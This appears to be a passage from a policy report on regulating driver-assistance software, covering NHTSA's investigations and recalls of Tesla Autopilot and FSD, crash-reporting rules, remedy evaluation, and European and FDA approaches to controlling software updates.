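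The European rules would also have prevented some design choices that the NTSB criticised in Ford's American cars. Under Regulation 171, a driver-assistance system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country, whereas BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph in its hands-on mode. A system may also activate only if the car's other safety systems are functional, which seems to rule out using it with emergency braking switched off.

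The need for approval also gives governments bargaining power. While Tesla still needed governments' votes, it tightened its driver monitoring, reduced how far the car could exceed the speed limit, and changed the system's name from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. In the United States, NHTSA would generally have to find a safety defect before it could order a change to the same software.

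## Finding defects after sale in the United States

No American official approves a Level 2 system before sale, so NHTSA learns from crashes and complaints whether one is dangerous. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) handles every kind of vehicle fault, from fuel leaks to driving software. When an airbag inflator bursts, investigators can examine the pieces and work out which cars contain the same part. Faulty driving software leaves no broken part to examine, and the maker may have replaced the software before investigators ask about it.

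### From a complaint to a recall request

ODI starts with owners' complaints and with data that manufacturers must send it, such as warranty claims. An investigator who notices a pattern rates it green, yellow or red by how often the problem occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. Managers discuss the most serious cases at a weekly "Hot Issues" meeting and decide whether to investigate. They may decline to investigate even a problem rated red.

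An investigation usually has two stages. In a preliminary evaluation, ODI asks the manufacturer for data and tries to establish how common and serious the problem is. If it is still concerned, it begins an engineering analysis, which looks more closely at the technical cause. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says this second stage typically precedes a recall.

ODI does not have to show that a defect exists before it begins either stage. The vehicle safety statute lets NHTSA conduct any investigation that may be necessary to enforce it, and manufacturers must answer the agency's questions. To order a recall, however, NHTSA must decide that a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and it may have to prove both the defect and the risk in court. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a "significant number of failures" can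 establish a defect, as long as the number is more than trivial. NHTSA usually asks the manufacturer to recall the vehicles voluntarily before it considers an order.

The Transportation Department's inspector general checked how long the two stages take, in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023):

| Stage | What ODI must decide | Target | Average, 2018–2019 sample | Average, 2021 sample |
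|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | Whether the problem deserves closer study | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
| Engineering analysis | Whether the evidence supports a recall | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days |

The improvement in 2021 may be smaller than it looks. Four of the eight investigations in that sample were still open when the auditors counted the days, and only one was an engineering analysis.

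ODI's main divisions grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021, but the number of investigations hardly changed. Staff told the auditors that they had too few resources to handle a surge in correspondence, and that manufacturers took time to answer. The auditors also followed ten high-priority problems that ODI had not yet decided whether to investigate. More than eight months later, ODI was still reviewing five, three of which had red ratings. In another case, ODI decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act, but four months later the manufacturer could not recall discussing the problem.

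NHTSA's deputy administrator, Sophie Shulman, replied that the agency does not wait for an investigation to close before holding a manufacturer accountable, Insurance Journal reported. She had a point, since NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 but opened only 88 investigations, because manufacturers often agree to a recall after informal talks. These talks are less likely to work when the two sides disagree about whether there is a defect. That is a particular problem with driver assistance, because the maker can argue that the driver should have corrected the software's mistake.

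### The Standing General Order

NHTSA used to learn about crashes involving automation from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it. In 2021 it issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires named carmakers and operators to report certain crashes. They must report a crash involving a Level 2 system within five days of learning of it if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. For automated driving systems, they must also report less serious crashes each month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

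The current rules date from an amendment that took effect in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if its only notable consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. Two companies no longer both have to report the same crash, and a company with nothing to report no longer has to say so every month. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the types of crash the agency removed seldom led to any follow-up or were unlikely to have involved much contribution from the automation. Most crashes are still reportable. But some of the lost reports could have been useful, since a car that steers itself into a ditch may need a tow truck without setting off an airbag.

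Between June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. The reporting order has been useful, and NHTSA plans to write it into its permanent regulations.

The reports cannot show which manufacturer's system is safest, because companies do not have to say how far their cars drive. Here are invented figures for two makers:

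| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 300 | 30 |
| Miles driven with the system on | 3 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Maker A has ten times as many crashes but a third of Maker B's crash rate. The order requires makers to report only the figures in the first row. Even the last row could mislead if Maker A's customers used the system mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. A maker whose cars send it crash data automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them.

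In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal urged NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size and road type. They note in their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that NHTSA regards the order as an early warning of defects and not as a way to compare companies. Crash reports can provide that warning without mileage, but they cannot confirm or refute Tesla's advertised claim that FSD is much safer than human driving. According to the letter, Tesla's own figures count a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of it. They would therefore omit a crash in which the software created a dangerous situation and the driver took control six seconds before impact, although NHTSA's 30-second rule would still cover it.

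The order also depends on companies to report on time. In August 2025, NHTSA began an audit of more than 100 Tesla reports after finding that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. According to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. One of the listed reports was among the four that prompted the inquiry into FSD in poor visibility, so that inquiry might have started sooner if Tesla had reported promptly.

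### Redacted crash reports

The public sees less of these reports than NHTSA does. A company that considers some details confidential can send NHTSA a full version and a redacted one for publication. The senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of its crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, but Tesla had redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also had to rely on redacted records.

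NHTSA can still investigate when crash reports are redacted, but others cannot easily check whether several crashes have the same cause or whether the agency has overlooked a pattern. As in the dispute over the Dutch approval, confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold a plain description of what happened on the road, because a competitor could hardly use it to copy the software. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether redacted information is confidential, and the senators asked why the agency lets Tesla withhold so much.

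### Three inquiries into Tesla's software

NHTSA's inquiries into Tesla show how the procedure handles different kinds of mistakes. These inquiries are separate from the agency's earlier investigation of Autopilot, which led to the 2023 recall.

| Subject | Opened | Evidence at opening | Vehicles at opening | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected braking | February 2022 | 354 complaints, no crashes | 416,000 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
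| FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | 4 crashes, one of them fatal | 2,410,002 | Engineering analysis |
| Traffic violations by FSD | October 2025 | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes | 2,882,566 | Preliminary evaluation |

### When the cameras cannot see

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD on hit and killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024. In October, the agency opened an inquiry with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which lists this crash and three others in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust.

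FSD relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021, Tesla began to phase out radar, and it introduced software to detect when the cameras' visibility was poor and warn the driver. Poor visibility is hard to detect because a camera facing a low sun still produces a picture. If glare hides the car ahead, a network may classify the washed-out picture as an empty road.

NHTSA suspects that the detection software often fails. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. A car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres each second, so a warning one second before impact is of little use. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

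In March 2026, after 517 days, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. It now covered nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and investigators planned to examine six more recent incidents. Tesla had started work on an improved detector the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) shows that the agency still did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA thinks there may be more crashes.

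Tesla cannot fix the problem simply by making the detector more sensitive. Suppose the cameras are seriously impaired for one minute in every 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also gives a false warning in 1% of clear ones. Over 100,000 minutes, it would produce:

100 × 0.95 = 95 correct warnings

99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false warnings

More than nine warnings in ten would be false, and drivers would probably learn to ignore them.

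On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the detector's thresholds and its counts of correct and false warnings, which it would need to make this calculation with real figures. It also asked for:

- monthly mileage since July 2024 in each driving mode, including manual driving
- the number of training and test examples that show fog, glare or dust, with ten random samples of each condition that triggers a warning
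- all materials related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us"
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed a warning of degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime.

NHTSA also listed 15 public statements and asked Tesla whether each was accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Such statements matter to the inquiry because drivers who believe the software can handle fog have less reason to take over when fog appears.

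NHTSA's questions about training data go further than the documents that Europe's Regulation 171 requires from an applicant. But a European authority can ask its questions while it can still withhold approval. NHTSA asked more than two and a half years after the pedestrian's death, about software already in millions of cars. Tesla had until 12 August to answer. The penalty for failing to answer fully is up to $27,874 a day for each violation, or about $10 million a year, a small sum for a company of Tesla's size.

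### Red lights and opposing lanes

The second FSD inquiry concerns cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 23 injuries and no deaths. At least some of the cars stopped at a red light and then drove on while it was still red. A driver who has felt the car stop has good reason to think it has recognised the light.

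Because the driver is responsible for supervising FSD, NHTSA is focusing on whether the car does something so unexpected, with so little warning, that even an attentive driver cannot stop it in time. This is a sensible way to apply defect law to a supervised system, but it makes the inquiry harder because investigators have to judge what the driver could have done as well as what the software did.

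Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. The Maryland police and transport authority helped NHTSA establish that the problem there might be repeatable, and Tesla took action to correct it. A cluster like this is unusually easy to investigate because someone can return and see whether the car repeats the mistake. But fixing the problem at one junction does not show that the software will handle a similar one elsewhere.

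Some drivers had noticed the problem well before the inquiry. One in Houston complained in 2024 that FSD "is not recognizing traffic signals", according to Carrier Management (2025). Tesla released an FSD update the week news of the inquiry broke. By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and 4 media reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla to report the miles driven with FSD on and off, and to assess whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. The inquiry was still open in March 2026.

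### Braking for no visible reason

The oldest of the three inquiries concerned what owners called "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) reports that the 354 complaints arrived over nine months. Drivers using cruise control, Autopilot or FSD at motorway speeds typically said that the car suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, with nothing ahead of it. Many said this happened on sunny days with shadows on the road. Some of the data also matched the timing of Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which preceded the failures in poor visibility too.

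Tesla released updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, within weeks of the inquiry opening. Complaints to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026. It had lasted more than four years, about 13 times the agency's target for a preliminary evaluation.

By then NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints and Tesla had received 25,731, or about one for every 27 of the 695,000 cars involved. An agency that relied on its own complaints would have seen less than a twentieth of those made. Neither set of complaints included a crash. By the rule of three, this suggests that fewer than about one in 8,600 such incidents led to a crash, assuming that drivers who crashed were as likely to complain as those who didn't.

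NHTSA had good grounds to close the case, although the fall in complaints is weaker evidence than it seems. Complaints had risen when the inquiry was in the news, so some of the fall may reflect fading publicity. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) does not give the mileage needed to calculate how often the cars still brake unexpectedly. The agency also said that closing the inquiry was not a finding that the cars had no safety defect.

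### What NHTSA finds early, late or never

NHTSA acts fastest on faults that many drivers notice and survive. It opened the braking inquiry about three months after complaints began to rise. Software updates also help, because a maker can correct the fault in every connected car before the investigation ends.

It is much slower with mistakes that occur only under an unusual combination of conditions. Nearly 11 months passed between the pedestrian's death and the visibility inquiry, and the preliminary evaluation took another 17. If the engineering analysis takes a full year, it will end in March 2027, more than three years after the death. In the meantime, the number of cars under investigation has grown by about 800,000. Tesla also kept changing the software while NHTSA was trying to assess it, whereas a mechanical part would have stayed the same.

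NHTSA never learns of many of the software's mistakes, because drivers correct them in time. If drivers catch 999 out of 1,000 dangerous mistakes, the crash reports contain at most one in 1,000. The senators' letter mentions former Tesla workers who described videos of cars nearly hitting children and passing a school bus with its stop sign extended. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report such events if nobody crashes. Yet these near misses are much better evidence of how well the software drives than the few crashes that drivers fail to prevent.

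NHTSA's method could also miss a small increase in ordinary crashes. If an update made crashes 10% more common across many roads and conditions, no single crash would look like evidence of a defect, and investigators would find no cluster like the one in Joppa. Even an analyst who knew the normal crash rate exactly would need data from enough driving to expect about 800 crashes at that rate before having a good chance of distinguishing the increase from random variation. NHTSA received nearly that many Level 2 reports in the second half of 2025, but they came from all manufacturers combined, and without mileage data nobody could calculate how many crashes to expect.

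## Ordering a recall and checking that it worked

Once a carmaker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA which vehicles are affected, what the danger is and how it plans to fix the defect. It must write to owners within 60 days, fix the vehicles free of charge and report each quarter on how many it has fixed. Owners usually have to take their cars to a workshop to have a mechanical fault fixed, whereas an over-the-air fix can reach the car before the owner receives the letter explaining it.

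### Why makers file most recalls themselves

If NHTSA finds a defect and the maker refuses to act, the agency convenes a panel to decide whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, an online copy of the agency's case list, describes mandatory recall orders as rare and estimates that about half of investigations end in a recall.

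NHTSA and the carmaker both have reasons to settle. If they do, NHTSA doesn't have to prove its case in court, and the carmaker avoids an official finding against it, describes the defect in its own words and proposes its own remedy. Over-the-air updates probably make settling easier, because sending software to two million cars costs far less than bringing them all into workshops. Tesla's recall of Autopilot in December 2023 was such a settlement.

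### The Autopilot investigation

Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring feature. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 13 August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. The agency moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022.

Investigators eventually reviewed 956 crashes, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). They set 489 aside, mostly because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the data were too thin. The other 467 fell into three groups:

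| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver turned Autosteer off by accident while moving the wheel, and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. In one, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path.

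NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains why the agency blamed Autopilot's weak monitoring of drivers. Investigators could measure how long the hazard was visible before impact in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them and for at least 10 seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 crashes with usable braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, even though these drivers had satisfied Autopilot's monitoring.

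These figures show that some drivers had stopped paying attention while Autopilot registered them as attentive, but not how often this happened, because they leave out every driver who looked up in time and braked. NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

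The agency therefore compared Autopilot's design with those of other Level 2 systems. In the others it tested, lane centring resumed by itself after a driver nudged the steering wheel. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched Autosteer off, while cruise control could stay on, so a driver who had not noticed would soon be in a moving car that nobody was steering. Investigators studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than 5 seconds after the driver overrode the steering. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use freely.

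### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between 16 October and 4 December 2023. On 5 December, Tesla decided to recall 2,031,220 cars, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It conceded only that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances.

That wording got the cars updated quickly but set no standard for how much misuse the controls had to prevent. A recall of weak tyres can specify the pressure that replacements must withstand. Without an equivalent figure for Autopilot, NHTSA and Tesla could later disagree about whether the remedy had worked.

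Cars leaving the factory had the new software by 7 December, and Tesla planned to start updating owners' cars on or soon after 12 December. It did not plan to post the letters until 10 February 2024. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that Autosteer has gone off | A new setting makes cruise control go off too, so the car slows noticeably | Owners of cars already sold had to turn the setting on, and could turn it off again |
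| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Drivers could still use it there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed the sensitivity |
| Drivers keep ignoring warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns | The number depended on whether the car had a cabin camera |
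| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen | Models 3 and Y only |

These changes altered the rules for supervising the driver, but did not make Autopilot better at detecting a stopped fire engine. The rules are deterministic and easy to inspect. For example, anyone can check that a suspension lasts a week. It was much harder to check whether the new rules would make drivers more attentive.

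### How many cars got the update

By January 2026, Tesla had fixed 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026):

2,007,492 ÷ 2,031,220 ≈ 98.8%

Recalls that require new parts usually do much worse than over-the-air ones. Two Tesla recalls that required new parts were for airbags that could tear (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967*, 2026) and for the wrong horn pads (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V172*, 2026). NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) covers an over-the-air remedy for failing power steering.

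| Recall | Remedy | Vehicles | Fixed by first report | Fixed by latest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Over the air | 2,031,220 | 89.7% | 98.8% (8th) |
| Power steering | Over the air | 376,241 | 99.8% | 99.9% (5th) |
| Airbag | Workshop | 487 | 25.1% | 74.9% (6th) |
| Horn pad | Workshop | 91 | 20.9% | 72.5% (5th) |

The workshop recalls covered very few cars, so their percentages are only a rough guide, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Another large software recall, for cars that might not detect an open bonnet, reached 99.3%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

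A recall's completion rate is a good measure of success when the remedy replaces a faulty part with a sound one. For Autopilot, it shows only how many cars received the software. A car counts as fixed even if its owner never turned on the new setting for accidental overrides.

### The inquiry into the remedy

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons for the new investigation, beginning with 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed accidental overrides. The agency listed no injuries.

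The crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they do not show whether the update reduced it. NHTSA's review had found 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. At that pace, there would have been about 75 crashes between the recall and the new inquiry. This comparison does not establish that the update prevented the other 55, because cars received it gradually, Tesla has reported many crashes months late, and NHTSA's count was preliminary.

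In a more informative test at the agency's own research centre, engineers covered the cabin camera in updated cars and found no difference in when warnings began between these cars and cars without the update. Some Teslas have no cabin camera, and any driver can tape over one. In those cars the update may have done little to make warnings start earlier, although the suspensions still applied. The engineers also found that a driver could change the optional setting for accidental overrides while the car was moving.

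NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released two related updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. The agency had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall. Loss of grip accounted for 145 of the crashes NHTSA had classified, but none of the recall's five changes dealt with it directly.

The same dispute had arisen over an earlier Autopilot update. Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla, quotes a letter in which NHTSA asked Tesla to file a recall for that update or give its "technical and/or legal basis for declining to do so". Teslarati argues that the update was a proactive improvement and not a response to a defect. The objection is reasonable, since makers might hold back improvements if each one counted as admitting a defect. But if an update does correct a safety defect and the maker doesn't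 file a recall, owners get no formal notice and NHTSA gets no quarterly count of the cars that have the update.

Tesla had until 1 July 2024 to answer NHTSA's 17 requests for information. In August, NHTSA (2024) gave it until the 28th to answer one of them, about its use of human-factors science, the study of how people use machines. RecallCheck still listed the inquiry as open in April 2026, about two years after it began, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since. Such inquiries are often slow. One into a Ford recall for fuel leaks took almost 19 months (NHTSA, *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2025), and another into a Ford recall for lost braking and steering assistance took more than 26 months (NHTSA, *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2026).

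### Fewer crashes or less driving

Some software remedies are fairly easy to judge. Tesla's power-steering recall dealt with irregular voltages, which an engineer can measure, and stress on a circuit board (Quartz, 2026). NHTSA closed that investigation in June 2026. A remedy meant to keep drivers attentive is harder to judge because it has to change what people do. The regulator needs to compare crashes before and after the remedy, and to know how far people drove with the system on in each period.

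Suppose an update adds so many warnings that some drivers stop using the system. These figures are invented:

| | Year before update | Year after update |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 100 million | 60 million |
| Crashes with the system on | 50 | 30 |
| Crashes per million miles with the system on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Miles with the system off | 100 million | 140 million |
| Crashes with the system off | 40 | 56 |
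| All crashes | 90 | 86 |

The system is exactly as dangerous per mile as before, but the maker could truthfully announce that crashes with it on had fallen by 40%. All crashes together fell by only 4%, because people drove themselves for the 40 million miles they would previously have driven with the system on. If unaided driving were more dangerous than driving with the system, at 0.6 crashes per million miles, total crashes would have risen from 110 to 114.

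Something similar could distort the real figures for Autopilot. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla removed Autosteer from the standard equipment of new cars in January 2026, so buyers now have to pay for software that steers. NHTSA's inquiry into the remedy does not cover crashes with Full Self-Driving on. If owners switch from Autopilot to Full Self-Driving, Autopilot crashes will fall even if nobody drives more safely.

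A change in how a company counts crashes can mislead in the same way. Senator Markey's office notes that Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes" for Full Self-Driving rests on a revised method. A regulator should apply one definition of a crash to the whole period.

In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for most of the data needed to check whether the recall had worked, including weekly mileage with the update, without it and with Autopilot off. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each of the five changes would prevent. A regulator would do better to get that prediction before the maker releases the remedy, so that both can test it against the results.

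### A comparison group

Crash rates can fall for reasons unrelated to a remedy, such as the end of winter, so a regulator can compare updated cars with similar cars still waiting for the update. Suppose the rate falls from 0.50 to 0.35 crashes per million miles in updated cars, and from 0.50 to 0.40 in the others. The update then accounts only for the difference between 0.40 and 0.35, a reduction of 12.5%. Comparing the updated cars only with their own earlier crash rate would overstate the reduction as 30%.

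Comparing cars that have the update with cars that don't shows whether a recall worked only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Owners who install updates late may have older cars or drive less, so the maker should send the update out in random order. Over-the-air delivery makes this easy, but it also usually leaves too few cars without the update to compare against within months. By Tesla's first quarterly report, only about one car in ten still lacked the Autopilot update.

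Crashes are also too rare for a short comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a remedy that prevents a quarter of crashes, each group would have to drive far enough to produce about 220 crashes at the old rate. NHTSA's review found 216 crashes in the whole fleet in a year, so comparing two halves of the fleet would take about two years. A regulator could not justify leaving a million defective cars unrepaired for that long.

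A random delay of a few weeks is easier to defend. In that time, investigators could compare events that are far more common than crashes, such as warnings and long looks away from the road. They would have to measure these the same way in every car. Fewer warnings could mean that drivers are paying more attention, or that the maker has made the monitoring less sensitive, as Tesla could have done when it adjusted the checks that follow activation.

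### Independent tests and side effects

For that reason, regulators should also run their own tests, as NHTSA did with the covered camera. They should try the tricks drivers are known to use, and recruit ordinary owners as well as engineers who know which warning is coming. Even then, a test that tracks only the eyes may overstate the benefit. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies automation, told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face the road and still "be a million miles away in your head". A better test would measure whether drivers respond to a hazard in time.

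The regulator also has to check that the remedy doesn't create new hazards. Tesla's optional setting makes the car slow down after an accidental override, which should alert the driver but could also surprise the driver behind. NHTSA excluded 165 crashes from its original review because another vehicle was at fault. If it does the same in the next review, it could miss rear-end crashes that happened because the remedy made the car slow down.

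## Controlling software changes after the first approval

An approval covers the version of the software that officials examined, but driving software may change every month. RDW spent more than 18 months assessing Tesla's driver-assistance system. If it spent that long on every update, owners would wait a year and a half for a fix to a known fault, while Tesla might write another 18 versions. Without any checks on updates, the approval would soon apply to a version that no car was running. Boeing took a similar risk when it strengthened MCAS without a new safety assessment.

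In the United States, Tesla can send out driver-assistance updates without asking a regulator first (Electrek, 2026). Other regimes review only some changes, so someone has to decide which ones to review. This is especially hard with a learned system, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on how the car drives.

### How a better version can get worse

A retrained network can improve on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose a maker runs both versions on the same 10,000 recorded scenes, with these invented results:

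| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 150 | 50 |

The old version got 9,800 of 10,000 scenes right and the new one got 9,900, so the error rate has halved. But 50 of the new version's 100 errors are in scenes that the old version handled correctly. If most of those 50 scenes show cyclists at night, the update has made the car more dangerous to cyclists, and a manufacturer that looks only at the total will not notice.

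Machine-learning researchers call these new errors negative flips. Sijie Yan and colleagues at Amazon studied them in image classifiers in 2021 and developed a training method that makes them less common.

In October 2021, Tesla released a faulty update, version 10.3 of its FSD test software. Elon Musk said Tesla's own testers had found that it was worse at some left turns at traffic lights, and drivers reported false collision warnings. Tesla withdrew the version within about a day and later recalled 11,704 cars. The case shows that an update can make a car worse, but Tesla blamed the false warnings on a communication fault between two chips, and Musk's remark does not establish that retraining caused the trouble with left turns.

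A new version can also pass all the old tests and still be more dangerous, if its mistakes are too rare for the tests to catch. Suppose the old version failed to stop for a child once in 100,000 encounters, and the new one fails once in 10,000. The chance that the new version passes 1,000 test runs in a row is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

The tests would usually miss a tenfold deterioration. Repeating them for every update makes them even weaker, because the maker can train the software to pass them. A regulator needs to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

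The regulator could also ask the maker for the scenes in which the old and new software versions behave differently. If they differ in one scene in 10,000, a library of 10 million recorded scenes will contain 1,000 such cases, few enough for people to review. Recordings cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the new version, so the maker would still need road tests.

### UN Regulation 156

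Under UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, officials audit the maker's procedures for preparing, checking and delivering software updates, then issue a certificate that lasts up to three years (UN, 2021). They can check at any time whether the maker still follows those procedures, and withdraw the certificate if it does not.

The manufacturer makes the first decision about each update. It must assess whether the update affects any approved system, or adds or alters a function. It must also consider whether the approval documents need changing and whether the old test results still cover the car. For every update, the manufacturer must record the purpose, the systems it may affect, whether approval was sought, and confirmation that the update passed the manufacturer's own checks.

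The regulation also links software to approvals through an identification number. For driver assistance, which comes under Regulation 171, this would be the R171SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The maker is required to change it only if a modification leads to an extended or new approval, so two cars can show the same number but run different software. To tell them apart, an official has to consult the maker's register, which lists the software versions covered by each number, along with data such as checksums for detecting alterations.

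Auditing the process is practical. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components, and could hardly retest each product whenever its software changed. The weakness is that the maker decides whether to ask for a new approval, and would rather avoid the cost and delay.

It is also hard to decide whether old test results still apply after an update to a learned system. If the update changes only the colour of a menu, the old braking tests clearly still apply. If the maker has retrained the network that detects pedestrians, a strict reader could say that none of the old tests apply, because they were run on different weights, while a more relaxed reader could say that they all do, because the system has the same function. The regulation counts both data and instructions as software, so it covers new weights, but it treats them the same way as an edited line of code.

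Governments are still working on the details. GlobalAutoRegs describes a proposal to add the identification numbers to the approval forms for Regulation 171 and several others, and to align Regulation 171's update rules with Regulation 156. It would separate software for cars already on the road from software for new cars, and avoid duplicate tests where possible. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a UN working group was discussing in May 2026 how approvals stay valid over time.

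### Plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices agree on future changes with it before the first sale. Its guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance explains when a change still requires a new application.

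The plan for a hypothetical program that detects bleeding in brain scans might let the maker retrain the program on images from new scanner models, provided that it still finds at least 95% of bleeds on every model, old and new. Using the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

The FDA and the maker therefore settle which changes are significant before either knows how an update will perform. This is the plan's main advantage over Regulation 156, because the maker cannot choose an easier test after seeing disappointing results. Setting a minimum for each type of scanner also guards against an update that improves the average but worsens results on one type.

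The same approach could work for parts of a driving system. A plan might let a carmaker retrain its pedestrian detector if the new version misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians in each of 20 categories, such as children, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes. By the rule of three, that would take 300 fresh pictures per category without a miss, or 6,000 in all, which a computer could check in minutes. Testing decisions such as when to give way would take much longer, because the car's actions affect what happens next. On a test track, 6,000 runs of ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours. A plan also covers only changes that someone anticipated, so an urgent fix for an unexpected hazard might need a separate review.

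### Permissions that NHTSA can revise

NHTSA has introduced a more flexible arrangement for automated driving systems, but not for driver assistance. In the past, when NHTSA attached conditions to an exemption from the federal standards, it set them once for the vehicles' whole lives. In its July 2026 notice, the agency calls this "often impractical and inefficient", because a service that starts at low speed in one small area may later operate entirely differently.

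Under the new approach, which NHTSA announced in June 2025, the exemption permanently requires the company to follow an operational authorisation, a separate document that sets out what the vehicles may currently do. NHTSA issues the first authorisation with the exemption, so the company can start at once. The agency can issue another when the company asks to do more or when a safety problem appears.

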